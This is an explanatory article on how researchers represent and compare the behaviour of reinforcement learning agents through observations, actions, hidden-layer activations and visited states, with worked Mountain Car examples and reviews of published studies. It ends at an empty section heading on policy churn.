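# Hidden-layer activations, observations and actions as representations of what a reinforcement learning agent does

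## What is a behaviour representation, and which signals can serve as one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a road with other cars. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training pushes the agent towards actions that bring a higher return. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy network implements this rule using a large number of learned weights. People can learn very little about what a trained agent does by reading its weights,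 so researchers usually record the agent as it acts and analyse the recordings.

A behaviour representation turns such recordings into vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for what an agent does, and includes a way to measure the distance between two vectors. The distance determines which situations, or which agents, count as alike. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives a formal version for whole policies. Its "behaviour characterization" consists of a function b that maps every policy to a point in a space of behaviours, and a function d that gives the distance between any two points. The distance must be non-negative and the same in both directions, and ideally it grows as two policies behave more differently.

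Researchers do not agree on what "behaviour" covers. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, complain that papers on explaining reinforcement learning use the word without a formal definition, some as a synonym for "policy". They propose a behaviour measure, a function m that takes a policy and returns one number. The number is higher the more strongly the policy shows a chosen pattern, such as a warehouse robot speeding up when it heads towards a person. Such a measure suits a researcher who already knows which pattern to look for. Representing behaviour as a vector, with a distance between vectors, can also reveal patterns that nobody has named yet.

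### One time step in Mountain Car

A small standard task makes the parts visible. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the version of the task in a widely used library of test environments, gives the agent two numbers at each step: the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. The agent answers with one number between −1 (full acceleration to the left) and 1 (full acceleration to the right). Two equations then move the car:

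- new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × action − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
- new position = position + new velocity

Suppose the car stands still at position −0.5. The policy network receives the pair (−0.5, 0). The first hidden layer forms weighted sums of the two numbers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and the next layer does the same with the results. The last hidden layer has 64 units in the Mountain Car policy that Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained and analysed in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*. The output layer combines these 64 values into a single acceleration. If that acceleration is 1, the new velocity is about 0.0013 and the new position about −0.4987. The network receives this pair as its next observation.

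The cosine term is gravity. At position 0 it reduces the car's velocity by 0.0025 per step, while the engine adds at most 0.0015, so a car that starts from rest in the valley cannot drive directly up the right-hand hill. It has to go up the left slope first and gather speed on the way down. A good policy therefore pushes away from the goal for part of the episode, which makes the task useful for studying behaviour even though it is small.

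### Why the return is not enough

The easiest description of an agent to obtain is its return, a single number that every training program already logs. But return can convey very little about what the agent did. In the version of Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* with three discrete actions (left, nothing, right), each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode stops after 200 steps. An agent that never accelerates scores −200, and so does one that rocks back and forth with good timing but falls just short of the flag. Among agents that succeed, a return of −120 shows only that the car took 120 steps, not which slope it climbed first.

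Kanervisto and colleagues used a task in which agents can earn the same return by different routes. An agent moves on a plane and earns reward only for moving "up", but a trap blocks the direct way. An agent that runs into the trap earns 0.65, while the best solution earns 3.7 by going round the trap on the left or the right. Two agents that pass on opposite sides and finish at the same height have the same return, but a record of their positions distinguishes them. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports two training runs in which three agents climb hills, with similar returns but entirely different paths.

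Differences in return give some information about behaviour. Kanervisto and colleagues used them to check their distance measure, reasoning that agents with different returns must behave differently. But agents with equal returns can differ in almost any aspect of their behaviour. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that performance figures don't show how an agent solves its task or when its policy might fail.

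### Observations, actions and hidden activations

Each stage of the time step leaves numbers that a researcher can record instead.

| Signal | In Mountain Car | Variants in other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | position and velocity | screen pixels, joint angles, text; or the simulator's full state |
| Action vector | one acceleration | the chosen action, the probabilities or scores of all actions, a list of motor commands |
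| Hidden activations | the 64 numbers of the last hidden layer | an earlier layer, several layers together, a recurrent state |

The observation is the input that the agent receives at one time step. It can differ from the state, which is the full condition of the environment. In Mountain Car the two are the same, because position and velocity determine what follows from any action, but an agent playing a card game sees only its own hand. A simulator often lets the researcher store facts that the agent never received, or a more convenient description of its situation, such as map coordinates for a robot that works from camera images. Such a record shows where the agent was, but not what it could have known.

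The action vector is the agent's output. In the discrete version of Mountain Car, recording only the chosen action omits how close the decision was. An agent that chooses "right" with probability 0.51 and one that chooses it with probability 0.99 produce the same log entry when both go right. Recording the probabilities of all three actions preserves the difference. Value-based agents have a network that estimates the expected return of each action, and these estimates can be recorded in place of probabilities.

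Hidden activations are the numbers that a layer between input and output produces at one time step. A network without memory computes them from the current observation alone, so they contain no information that the observation lacks, but they change which time steps lie close together. The activations of a network with memory can also contain information from earlier steps. If the Mountain Car agent doesn't observe velocity, for example, position −0.5 is ambiguous, because the car passes it rolling both left and right, and the correct push depends on the direction. A recurrent network can resolve this because it carries some of its activations, the recurrent state, from one step to the next. Its actions can then vary systematically with its internal information while the observation stays fixed, a pattern that *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*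 (Galozy, 2026) calls "behavioural dependency". Someone who had recorded only the current observation and the action would see the same observation followed by different actions and might attribute the difference to chance.

### From one moment to a whole policy

A vector can represent a moment, a segment, an episode or an entire policy. The 64 activations recorded at step 82 represent that moment without further processing. A segment is a run of consecutive steps, such as the swing up the left slope. Remman and Lekkas treat each episode as a path through the space of activations, cut the path where its course changes rapidly, and group the pieces. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also looks for behaviours inside episodes, using recorded trajectories (the sequences of observations and actions). It reports that the group label switches as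 soon as the agent changes behaviour.

Whole episodes differ in length, and one cannot subtract a 90-step recording from a 140-step one. Researchers therefore average over the steps, keep only the final state, or train a second network to compress each trajectory into a vector of fixed size. Representing a policy requires many episodes or a fixed list of observations on which to query it. Rachum and colleagues use a fixed list. A similar measure for Mountain Car might be the average push to the right over a fixed set of observations in which the car is already rolling right. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) lists encoded histories of states and actions, discrete codes for trajectories, and distributions over state-action pairs among the existing ways to represent a policy. It notes that many methods use such representations without calling them policy representations.

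A problem can be visible in one unit of behaviour, such as a whole policy, but not in another, such as a single action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well except that it answers 10% of all requests with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. No single choice needs explaining, because the song itself is fine. A method that examines one moment at a time will therefore miss the fault, which exists only across many requests. Rachum and colleagues also pooled the papers covered by three earlier surveys and counted 192 on explaining whole policies, 105 on single actions and 11 on trajectories.

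### Dimensionality reduction, clustering and probes

Dimensionality reduction maps long vectors to short ones while preserving chosen distance relationships between them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest. t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP are nonlinear methods that mainly keep near neighbours close together; PaCMAP also tries to preserve the overall layout. Remman and Lekkas found that 13 principal components held 99.9% of the variance in their 64 activations, so they used PaCMAP to reduce each vector to 13 numbers. Some of the 64 units were constant or nearly duplicated others. The network's input has only two numbers, so the activations can form at most a two-dimensional surface. That surface is curved, so PCA, which uses straight directions, needs more than two of them to represent it.

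Clustering sorts vectors into groups whose members lie close together. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Density-based methods group vectors in crowded regions and leave isolated ones unassigned, so the choice of method can greatly affect how many vectors are grouped. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes sentences in a language model's reasoning by 2,880 activations each, reduced to 100 principal components. K-means with 12 groups assigned every sentence to a group, while the density-based method HDBSCAN left 77.1% of them unassigned as noise.

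Clustering also doesn't label the groups it finds. In that study, the researchers described the groups only afterwards, by reading examples and comparing them with separate annotations. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets its clusters using the map. Its k-means clusters of recurrent-layer activations, reduced to two dimensions with UMAP, often matched distinct stretches of a well-trained agent's path. The number of clusters in its example, four, was an input to the algorithm, so it isn't a finding about the agent.

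A probe is a small model trained to predict, from hidden activations, a quantity the researcher has chosen in advance. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a robot policy: feed recorded observations through the network, store each layer's activations, pair them with the target values, and fit a linear map from activations to targets. For Mountain Car, the target could be the number of steps left before the goal, and the probe could be a weighted sum of the 64 activations, fitted on some episodes and tested on others. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier researchers used linear probes to study planning in reinforcement learning agents. An accurate probe shows that a simple model can read the information from the activations, but it does not show whether the agent's own output layer uses it.

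### Naming the job

Whether observations, actions or activations make the best representation depends on what the representation is for. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers, finds no agreed way to classify them, and sorts them by what they try to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions or the policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, instead distinguish an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. They show that explanations that fail to separate the three can be misleading or wrong. For choosing a signal, most research falls under four purposes.

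One use of a behaviour representation is to group the moments of a single agent's behaviour into phases. If a Mountain Car agent only ever pushes fully left or fully right, its actions form only two groups, which are too coarse to distinguish the run-up from the final climb. Position and velocity separate those phases easily. Remman and Lekkas clustered activations for this purpose, then mapped the clusters onto position and velocity to interpret them. They did not cluster the observations or actions in the same way, so their study supports the claim that activations can work here but does not show whether they work better.

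The same coarse actions may, however, be well suited to comparing agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents through the states in which their policies disagree. It argues that separate summaries of two good agents could show the same important states and the same optimal action in each, so a reader couldn't tell how the agents differ.

Behaviour representations can also be used to predict whether an attempt will succeed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) turns each step of a language-model agent's attempt into a vector built from its action and observation, groups these vectors into discrete states, and predicts the result from the path through the states. In a medical task, the researchers removed the last step of every attempt because the closing diagnosis reveals the graded answer. A predictor with access to that step could score well without learning anything about how successful attempts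 unfold.

Explaining why an agent took an action demands the most of a behaviour representation, and a record of actions alone is not enough. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert's choices, starting each from different random weights. They used a model checker, a program that works through the reachable states of a formally described environment, to identify networks that visited the same states and took the same actions there. Some of these networks still differed in which input features influenced their output most. The networks learned by imitation, without any reward, and the influence scores are estimates from gradients (how much the output shifts when an input changes slightly). Even so, no log of what these agents observed and did in that environment could distinguish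 them. Finding out which features a given network relies on requires examining its internals or testing it on inputs it would never otherwise meet.

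## What does each signal keep, and what does it lose?

In an agent without memory, the hidden activations contain no information about the environment that isn't already in the observation. Information passes from the state of the environment to the observation, then to the hidden activations and finally to the action. Each stage can preserve, rearrange or drop information, but it can't add any.

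### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information of two quantities, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) states the data-processing inequality as I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. If X is the observation, Y is any fact about the environment, and t is the part of the network leading up to a hidden layer, then the activations hold at most as much information about Y as the observation does. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the argument to information about which features belong to which object, and proves that no layer of a deterministic network can hold more of it than the layer before.

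Many policies sample their actions at random, so the last stage is not strictly a function. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) gives a bound that allows random steps. If X influences Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y) or I(Y;Z). A sampled action therefore contains no more information about the current state than the activations that produced it. It can contain more about the next state, because the activations determine only the action probabilities, and the next state depends on which action is sampled.

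Activations are still worth recording because they can make information easier to extract. Mutual information measures what could be extracted with unlimited computing power. For example, an encrypted message has as much information about its topic as the plain text, but someone without the key can use only the plain text. *A Theory of Usable Information* calls what can be extracted with limited computing power "usable information", and processing can increase it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. The vectors contain no more information than the sentences, but other programs get much better results from the vectors. Clustering is a very limited way to extract information because it uses only the distances between vectors, which the network changes.

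### Three moments with the same action

Suppose an agent observes its distance to a goal, its distance to a threat, and the brightness of the scene. Its network has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, 5 − goal distance) and h2 = max(0, 5 − threat distance). The agent moves right if h1 + h2 is greater than 0.

| Moment | Observation (goal, threat, brightness) | Activations (h1, h2) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
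| A | (1, 9, 0) | (4, 0) | right |
| B | (1, 9, 20) | (4, 0) | right |
| C | (9, 1, 0) | (0, 4) | right |

At A and B, the goal is near and h1 alone produces the move. At C, the threat is near and h2 produces it. This difference can't be recovered from the action or the score h1 + h2, because the action is the same all three times and the score is always 4. The observations differ, but in straight-line (Euclidean) distance A is 20 from B and only 11.3 from C, so a clustering algorithm would group A with C. In the activations, A is 0 from B and 5.7 from C, so the algorithm would instead group A with B, the two moments at which the agent moved for the same reason.

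The activations do this by losing information. If the three moments are equally common, the observation carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, enough to identify the moment exactly. The activations carry 0.92 bits because they distinguish only C from the other two, and the action carries none. In this example, the activations lose only the brightness, which plays no part in the decision.

A hidden layer doesn't necessarily discard information that has no effect on the action. If the network had a third hidden unit equal to the brightness, with an outgoing weight of zero, the agent's action for each observation would stay the same. But the activations at B would become (4, 0, 20), so A would be 20 from B and still 5.7 from C. Clustering the activations would then put A with C, as clustering the observations would.

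### What trained agents merge, separate and carry along

Grouping moments by action is very coarse. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of state abstractions, ways of treating different states as one. The finest, bisimulation, merges states only if they lead to the same rewards and the same later behaviour of the environment. The coarsest merges all states with the same best action. A network's hidden features can also count as a state abstraction, but their place in the hierarchy isn't fixed in advance.

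Two agents can receive the same observation and take the same action for different reasons. Beechey and colleagues imagine two vehicles at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. The first turns right if the sign points right and ignores the distance. The second turns right if the sign points right or shows 10 miles. Each chooses at random when it lacks the information it uses. When both can see that the sign points right and shows 10 miles, both turn right with certainty, so a log of observations and actions would contain identical entries for the two vehicles. Shapley values, which divide the credit for an action among the input features, give direction 0.5 and distance 0 for the first vehicle, and 0.25 each for the second.

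Observations have the opposite fault. They separate moments that differ only in irrelevant ways. A driving agent's camera image, for example, changes with the weather and the time of day. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder, the early part of a network, to ignore such changes. They trained the distance between two hidden vectors to approximate a bisimulation metric, which adds the difference in immediate reward to the difference in what is likely to follow.

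*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines a "denoising factor" to measure how well an encoder filters out irrelevant noise. Pos is the average distance between the hidden vectors of observations that share the same task-relevant state but carry different noise. Neg is the average distance between the hidden vectors of observations drawn at random from those the agent meets. The factor is (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos), so it lies between −1 and 1, and a value above 0 means that noise moves the vectors less than a typical change of situation does. A rough version for the example above, with A–B as Pos and A–C as Neg, gives −0.28 for the raw observations, 1 for the two hidden units, and −0.56 with the brightness unit added. The three-unit network therefore exaggerates the difference between A and B even more than the observations do.

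Luo and colleagues tested seven training methods on 34 simulated control tasks with several kinds of noise. Zhang and colleagues' method consistently came last, while a standard algorithm with no special training against noise did reasonably well. In one setting, Luo and colleagues mixed the task variables with noise using an invertible matrix, and returns fell markedly for all seven methods as the noise grew. The observation still contained every task variable, which the inverse matrix would have recovered exactly, so the difficulty came entirely from how the information was arranged.

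How much irrelevant information activations carry depends partly on the training objective. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that training a network to reconstruct every pixel does not encourage it to discard distractions, while a network trained to predict its own future vectors keeps whatever is predictable over time, which would include a steadily drifting cloud. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) measured irrelevant information by testing how well a classifier could identify, from the hidden vectors alone, which environment they came from, which has no bearing on the task. Networks trained to predict expected future rewards kept about as much of this information as those trained with two rival methods, but networks trained to predict a fuller description of the reward distribution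 kept less.

Activations can also lose information a researcher wants. The two-unit network above gives h1 = 0 whether the goal is 6 or 60 away. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) trained linear probes on the activations of video game agents after 50 million frames of training, and the probes recovered the game state poorly compared with the paper's baselines. The paper calls this result preliminary. A linear probe may do poorly because the network dropped the variable, or because the network holds it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

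### What memory adds

A recurrent network computes its recurrent state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation, so the recurrent state is a function of the whole history of observations and actions. The data-processing inequality still applies, with the history in place of the current observation. The recurrent state can therefore hold information that the current observation lacks, but only if that information is in the history.

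*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) estimates how close trained networks come to this limit. In its T-maze, the agent sees in its first observation whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a long corridor, and must remember this until it reaches the junction. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 equally likely combinations of position and maze layout, so complete knowledge amounts to log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The recurrent states of the best agents held about 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum return.

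The same networks also retained information that was irrelevant to the task. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had nothing to do with the treasure, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. Information about these variables declined during training but didn't disappear. With four such variables, the recurrent state still held more information about them than about the maze. The amounts of information kept changing long after the agent had reached the best possible return, so activations can change substantially while performance stays the same.

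An agent's memory can make an event easy to detect even if it can't be identified from any single observation. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated houses using only seven numbers per step: the coordinates of the goal, the agent's own coordinates and its heading. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier could tell from their recurrent state, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. This can be inferred from the history because an agent that tries to move forward 25 centimetres and barely changes position has probably hit something. Anyone with the log could make the same inference, but only if they thought to check for collisions.

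The agents' memory also loses parts of the history. When Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions from the recurrent state, the decoders made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves than on the rest of the path. Another decoder drew floor plans from the recurrent state and often predicted a wall that the agent had never touched, parallel to the one it had followed. This is consistent with the inequality because the decoder had learned from other houses that walls often come in pairs, so part of the prediction came from its own weights. An accurate decoder doesn't show that everything in its output was present in the activations.

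What an agent needs to remember can depend on its own habits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which a green or purple cue at the start indicates which goal to choose. An agent with memory could remember the cue until it reaches the goal. But once it has learned to go up after green and down after purple, its location reveals the cue, and it no longer needs to remember it. When Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents' returns fell, which suggests that they had been relying on location. The information in a signal therefore also depends on which episodes the researcher records. Location identifies the cue perfectly in a log of normal episodes, but not in a log of icy ones.

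### Scaling and the choice of distance

The comparison of A, B and C used raw numbers and straight-line distance. Other reasonable choices change the result for both the observations and the network with the unused brightness unit.

| Distance | Observations: A–B | Observations: A–C | Three hidden units: A–B | Three hidden units: A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, raw values | 20 | 11.3 | 20 | 5.7 |
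| Straight line, each number divided by its standard deviation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Angle between the vectors | 66° | 77° | 79° | 90° |

With either alternative, A is closer to B than to C, even in the observations. Measuring brightness in larger units, so that 20 becomes 0.2, would have the same effect. So if a study finds that activations group moments better than observations do, the result may be due to how the observations were scaled, unless the study tried more than one scaling.

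These alternatives also have problems. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every number equal influence, so a property described by several numbers has more influence than a property described by one. If the agent had three identical brightness sensors, the scaled distance from A to B would be 3.7, again more than the distance from A to C. A camera image may contain thousands of background pixels. The same problem affects activations when several units nearly duplicate each other, as some did in Remman and Lekkas's Mountain Car network. Comparing angles ignores the lengths of the vectors. The activations (4, 0) and (1, 0) point in the same direction, although the goal is 1 away in one case and 4 away in the other.

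These choices affect results. Luo and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales every hidden vector to the same mean and spread, improved the return and the denoising factor for most methods. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* attributes the poor performance of Zhang and colleagues' method with unfamiliar distractions to the distance it uses. In theory, the method should compare predicted next states by their bisimulation distance, but the implementation uses Euclidean distance.

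Remman and Lekkas obtained 17 clusters from the raw activations of their Mountain Car agent. One of these mixed at least three kinds of behaviour, including pushing right while rolling right and pushing left while rolling left. They obtained 42 clusters from the same agent and recorded episodes after reducing the activations with PaCMAP, which chooses each point's neighbours using distances adjusted for how crowded its surroundings are.

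Comparing sequences requires further decisions, such as how to account for time. *Learning from the Test* (2026) compares episodes using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences in time to find their best match. It then merges the closest groups until the distance between them passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer behaviours, but for Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, the method still found hundreds at the highest of three thresholds. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* includes time in its similarity measure by combining how close two situations are with how often one leads to the other.

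Moments with similar activations may not look similar to a person. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* scaled the vectors for reasoning sentences to length one, so that only direction counted, and grouped them into 12 clusters. Agreement between these clusters and separate labels for each sentence's function was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Raw distances between activations are especially unreliable for comparing different networks, because multiplying a unit's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the distances without changing any action.

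### What a researcher needs access to

Observations and actions require only a log, so they can be studied even when nobody can run the agent any more. *Divergent Paths* uses such logs, with up to 50 attempts at the same task, and doesn't need the activations of the language model that produced them. *Learning from the Test* finds its groups using only recorded sequences of states.

Calculating activations requires the network, including its weights and any processing it applies to its inputs. If the network has no memory, a researcher can calculate them later by feeding it the stored observations, as Remman and Lekkas did with the states from 100 episodes. This method won't work if the agent acted on camera images but the log contains only map coordinates.

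For a recurrent network, the log also has to reach back far enough. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent state of their blind agents from a limited number of recent observations, starting each time from an empty memory. With one observation, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their performance kept improving until the window covered about 1,000 steps, half the maximum episode length. A log that begins halfway through an episode may therefore produce activations quite unlike those the agent had. Recording the recurrent state as the agent runs avoids this but takes more storage. For the blind agents, the recurrent state takes 3,072 numbers per step, compared with 7 for the observation.

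A third kind of access falls between a log and the full network: a researcher can submit new observations and receive the agent's actions, but can't inspect the network. This would be enough to tell Beechey and colleagues' two vehicles apart. If the researcher covered the direction on the road sign but left the distance of 10 miles visible, one vehicle would turn right every time and the other only half the time.

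## Is a whole policy better described by its actions or by the states it visits?

Researchers who can only submit observations to a policy and read off its actions can still compare two whole policies. They give both the same observations and measure how far the resulting actions differ. The other option is to run each policy and compare the states it visits. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula that contains both descriptions:

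μ(s,a) = d(s) × π(a|s)

Let d(s) be how often a policy visits state s, π(a|s) the probability that it takes action a there, and μ(s,a) how often the two occur together. Action measures compare policies by π, and state measures compare them by d. In the few direct tests, state measures have mostly worked better for telling finished policies apart, and action measures for limiting how much a policy changes during training.

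### Action distance on a fixed set of states

A common action measure is the total variation distance, which Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, define for one state as

W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

W is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to turn one policy's action probabilities in a state into the other's. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no action in common). The distance between two policies is the average of W over a chosen set of states. The table lists the probabilities of left, nothing and right in a made-up case from Mountain Car.

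| Situation | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| rolling left | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| rolling right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 |
| standing still on the left slope | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

If the three situations count equally, the distance is 0.4. If each is weighted by how often the car is in it, say 18%, 80% and 2% of the time, the distance is 0.056. The distance therefore depends on how states are weighted as well as on the formula.

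For continuous actions, researchers often compare two policies using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) averages it over stored states to measure how far an altered network has moved from the original. When both policies draw their actions from normal distributions with the same fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between the two mean actions, divided by 2σ². For example, mean accelerations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a σ of 0.2 give a divergence of 0.5.

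*RevengeBench* (2026), a test of how well an agent can reconstruct a hidden game-playing policy, takes its states from games that the hidden policy plays. If the states came from the reconstruction's own games, it could score well by visiting only those where the hidden policy's action is easy to guess. The benchmark measures the distance between two actions according to their type. In BattleSnake, where a move is a single direction, two actions either match or don't, while in poker the distance between two raises depends on their sizes.

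### Where action distance misleads

A measure based only on actions can't distinguish actions that have large effects from those that have none. Kanervisto and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of policies on five-by-five grids. Their action distance adds up the differences in the probability of each move in each cell. Their state distance adds up the differences in how often the two policies visit each cell, estimated from ten thousand episodes per policy.

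In one scenario, the environment becomes increasingly random, so the agents' choices matter less. Both agents eventually wander in the same way, and the state distance between them becomes small, but the action distance stays large. In another grid, a single action at a doorway decides whether the agent gets to the other side. The two policies choose almost the same actions, yet one gets through only when the environment's randomness pushes it. In the third scenario, the action distance is high even though the policies differ only in cells they can't reach and so behave identically.

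Some of these failures are easier to avoid with a better action measure than others. The unreachable cells are a problem only because the measure includes every cell, and averaging over visited states would remove them. Whether the random environment is a failure depends on the question. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts it as a strength that action measures show what an agent is trying to do even when the environment changes the outcome. Two agents on a slippery floor may slide around in the same way while one pushes left and the other right, but they would move differently once the floor dried.

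The doorway is harder to deal with, because it remains a single state among many even when the average covers only visited states. A lemma in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapted from earlier work, shows how much can hang on so small a difference. It counts visits with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In terms of total variation, the lemma implies

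difference in visited states ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × average difference in actions

Each disagreement can send the two agents to different states for the rest of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 99, so policies that differ by only 0.01 on average may have almost no states in common. The inequality gives no lower limit, so policies with very different actions may visit exactly the same states.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give an example of this from a football simulator in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*. A player who stands idle at the back can output random actions without affecting the attack, but measures based on actions then rate the team's strategy as very different. The paper also compares several equally short paths across a grid. Two run close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge, so a person would call the first two similar. The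 straight-line distance between action vectors is 2.6 for the two diagonal paths, but only 1 for one of them and the edge path. A measure of how far the visited cells of one path would have to move to match those of another gives the expected order, with 5.7 for the first pair and 11.3 for the second.

Counting visits also ignores how far apart states are. Two paths that share no cells are as different as possible on a measure of overlap, whether they run side by side or along opposite edges. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend measures that include the distance between states, but this raises the scaling problem again because someone has to decide how to calculate that distance.

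Fu and colleagues also compared the two signals directly. Their algorithm trains four policies one after another and rewards each for differing from the earlier ones. In three football scenarios, it found 3.0 visibly distinct strategies on average when the reward depended on state distance. When they changed only the reward, to an action measure, it found 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7. Each average comes from three training runs that varied considerably, so only the last gap is large enough to be good evidence of a difference. In two StarCraft battles where every unit had to fight, another method, which uses an action measure, came close to the state-based versions and beat one of them in the harder battle, even though the score measured the variety of visited states. Action measures seem to do worst when many actions have no effect.

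### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues' own way of describing a policy, the policy supervector, uses only visited states. They borrowed the technique from speaker recognition, where it turns recordings of different lengths into vectors of one length. It has five steps:

1. Run every policy for the same number of episodes and store each state it visits.
2. Pool the states of all the policies and fit a mixture of K Gaussians, which are clouds of points that each have a centre, a spread and a weight.
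3. For each policy, move the centres towards its own states. If n of the policy's states belong to a cloud and their average is E, the new centre is αE + (1 − α) × old centre, where α = n / (n + 16). A state between two clouds counts partly towards both.
4. Join the K new centres into one long vector, the supervector.
5. For two policies, take the squared difference between their centres for each cloud, divide it by the cloud's variance, multiply it by the cloud's weight, add up the results and halve the sum.

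Suppose a cloud has its centre at 0, a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5. One policy has 48 states in the cloud, with an average of 1, so α is 0.75 and the cloud's centre moves to 0.75 for that policy. Another policy has no states in the cloud, so the centre stays at 0 for that one. The cloud then adds about 0.56 to the distance between the two policies.

The pooled mixture gives every policy the same starting point, and the 16 in the formula stops a few states from moving a centre far. But the method ignores the order of the states. It also moves only the centres, so it can miss differences in how often policies visit the same region. For example, α is 0.98 for a policy with 1,000 states in a cloud and almost 1 for a policy with 100,000, so their centres end up in nearly the same place if those states have the same average. Kanervisto and colleagues note that one could also adapt the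 weights and spreads.

They tested the method on five control tasks from the Gym library, with observations ranging from 3 numbers (Pendulum) to 24 (BipedalWalker). In each task, they trained three agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the action probabilities. They saved 100 versions of each agent during training, 1,500 policies in all, and recorded 200 episodes per policy. They then measured distances three times, using samples of 10 to 100 episodes. A good measure should correlate with differences in return and give similar distances each time.

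Supervectors with 64 clouds gave the most stable distances when there were few episodes. Fitting a single Gaussian to each policy's states and training a classifier to recognise each policy's states also produced distances that correlated with return differences, but both methods needed many episodes to settle. Dividing every state variable into ten bins and counting visits worked well in small tasks, but BipedalWalker would have needed 10²⁴ cells, and the program ran out of memory. A learned encoder of whole trajectories did poorly and took four days on BipedalWalker. Kanervisto and colleagues chose the number of clouds using the same experiments, so supervectors may do somewhat worse on new tasks.

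Kanervisto and colleagues left action measures out of the benchmark because they thought the grid scenarios had already shown that such measures can't be trusted. Their results therefore support supervectors over some other state measures, but not over action distance. The comparison with returns would also have favoured state measures, since the rewards in these tasks depend closely on the states an agent visits.

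Measures based on actions and measures based on states may often agree in ordinary training. PPO restricts changes in action probabilities, and Kanervisto and colleagues varied this restriction while tracking the supervectors. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the total distance a policy covered during training grew from 4.5 under the tightest restriction to 21.5 under the loosest. It reached 29.4 with A2C, which has no such restriction. The pattern did not hold in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and A2C covered less than half the distance of PPO at its usual setting.

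### Policy churn

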